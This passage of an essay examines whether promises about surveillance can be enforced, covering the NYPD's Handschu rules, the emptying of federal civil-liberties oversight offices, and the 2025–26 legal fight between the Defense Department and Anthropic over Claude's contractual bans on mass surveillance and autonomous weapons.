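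In 2002, a year after the attacks of 11 September, the city asked the court to loosen the rules. David Cohen, a former CIA official who ran the police department's intelligence division, argued that waiting for evidence of a crime could mean acting too late. Judge Charles Haight agreed in early 2003. The police could now open an inquiry on the mere possibility of a crime, without asking the panel first, and could attend any event open to the public.

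Within weeks, lawyers learned that officers had been asking arrested antiwar protesters about their political views and recording the answers on a form. Haight then made the new rules part of his order, so that he could punish the police for contempt if they broke them.

In 2011 the Associated Press began reporting that the police had been mapping Muslim neighbourhoods and sending informants into mosques, cafes and student groups. The lawyers in the Handschu case went back to court. Because the case was still open, they could question a police commander, Thomas Galati, under oath. He testified in 2012 that the unit responsible for the mapping had not produced a single lead since he took charge in 2006.

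In 2013 the city council overrode the mayor's veto to create an inspector general for the police department. In 2016 the inspector general examined a sample of closed investigations and found that the police could usually give a valid reason for opening them. But more than half had continued after their authorisation ran out, and requests to use informants or undercover officers hardly ever explained why a particular case needed them. More than 95% of the people under investigation were Muslim or had some connection with Islam.

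By then the two sides had agreed on a new settlement that would put a civilian lawyer on the committee that reviews these investigations. Haight refused to approve it in October 2016, partly because of the inspector general's findings, and said the civilian needed more power. Under the version he approved in March 2017, the civilian can report violations to the judge at any time, and the mayor can't abolish the position without the court's permission. The settlement also bars investigations in which religion, race or ethnicity is a substantial or motivating factor.

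The Handschu rules did very little to protect a Muslim student in Brooklyn in 2008. The police were sending informants to groups like hers without the court's knowledge. Haight could have punished violations, but nobody outside the department was reading the files, so the chance of detection was close to zero. The student first got reliable information from reporters, much as the activists of 1971 had.

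The rules did more once the story was out, because the lawyers didn't have to start a new case or prove that they had a right to sue. A judge who had been following the police for over 30 years could also reject a deal that both sides had signed. Few other promises about surveillance seem to have stayed enforceable in court for so long. Having a civilian who sees the files should improve detection too, though the mayor appoints that person and the public has to trust them to speak up.

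### Oversight offices that a government can empty

A government can also weaken a promise without changing its wording by removing the people who check that it is kept. If the chance of detection in the earlier example falls from 50% to 10%, the $50 million penalty is no longer enough to deter a violation.

Congress created the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties along with the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. The office investigated complaints about the department, including ones from immigrants in detention. In March 2025 the department cut nearly all of the office's staff, as well as the staff of two smaller offices that dealt with immigrants' complaints. A spokeswoman said the offices had slowed immigration enforcement and acted as "internal adversaries". After civil rights groups sued, the department told the court it would continue the work the law requires, with far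 fewer people. An official could still truthfully tell an immigrant that the department has a civil rights office.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews federal counterterrorism programmes, including the NSA's surveillance. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members. Another seat was already empty, so the board was left with one member, too few to do any significant work, Newsday reported. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, arguing that members who could be fired at will would be afraid to criticise the government.

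In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the firings of members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board were illegal. Unlimited power to remove members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", he wrote, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order in July. It later put the appeal on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in another case about the president's power to fire officials (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

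The United States had also used the board to reassure other countries. LeBlanc pointed out in an interview with Just Security that the agreement allowing European companies to send personal data to America depends partly on the board's independent reports. Europeans who accepted that assurance were relying on a board whose members the president could remove within a week.

Private lawsuits are harder to shut down than a single agency because thousands of people can bring them, and reporters with access to logs don't depend on government pay. A law that relies on several kinds of enforcers is therefore more credible than one that relies on an agency alone.

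### What a company's ban is worth

AI companies also make promises about surveillance in their own policies, but these promises can be easy to withdraw. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and in February 2025 it deleted the pledge.

Some companies do enforce their policies. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and in September cut off the unit's access to some services. But it acted only after reporters had found the problem, and The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

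The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether such a ban would hold when a government objected to it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the terms for defence work had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

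On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use an emergency law to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Defense Department the same day.

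The courts have disagreed about the label. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, though the department was free to choose another supplier. In September the appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to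 grant the request.

The government has a serious argument. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". An army can't easily plan around a supplier that might add conditions later. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued that officials who answer to the public, not companies seeking profit, should set the terms of war (AFPI). Someone who fears surveillance could accept that argument and still want the ban, as long as Congress wrote it.

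The department also gave its own assurance in February, when its spokesman said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the department would have given up little by signing Anthropic's ban, so its refusal looks like evidence against the assurance. The evidence is weak, though, because the department may only have objected to a company deciding, in the middle of an operation, what counts as mass surveillance.

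Anthropic's refusal is better evidence about Anthropic. The company told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which makes the refusal a very costly signal. Defence officials suspected it of using the dispute for publicity, and the dispute may have won it some customers, but a company that cared only about appearances would probably have settled for vaguer wording.

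A company may be willing to keep a promise but unable to do so. The court found that Anthropic's ban was purely contractual. The company can't see what the department asks Claude, and can't change or switch off a model once the department has it. The California judge relied on these limits to dismiss the fear of sabotage. The same limits are bad news for people worried about surveillance, because Anthropic could not have noticed a breach even while the ban was in force.

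The government also made it harder to deter other companies from breaking their promises. Suppose a company would earn $10 million by breaking a promise and lose $100 million to a blacklisting by keeping it. Breaking the promise then leaves it $110 million better off, so with a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $220 million to deter it. Few users or regulators can threaten an AI company with a penalty that large.

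The Defense Department needs only one supplier to say yes. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. If four companies each had an independent 80% chance of holding out under this pressure, the chance that all four would hold out is 41%. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, pointed to how much data the department and other agencies already collect. Any capable model could help search it.

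Even a ban that every company kept would leave some people out. Anthropic's terms protected "Americans" from mass surveillance and allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence. Neither those terms nor OpenAI's promise to "U.S. persons" clearly protected a student on a visa.
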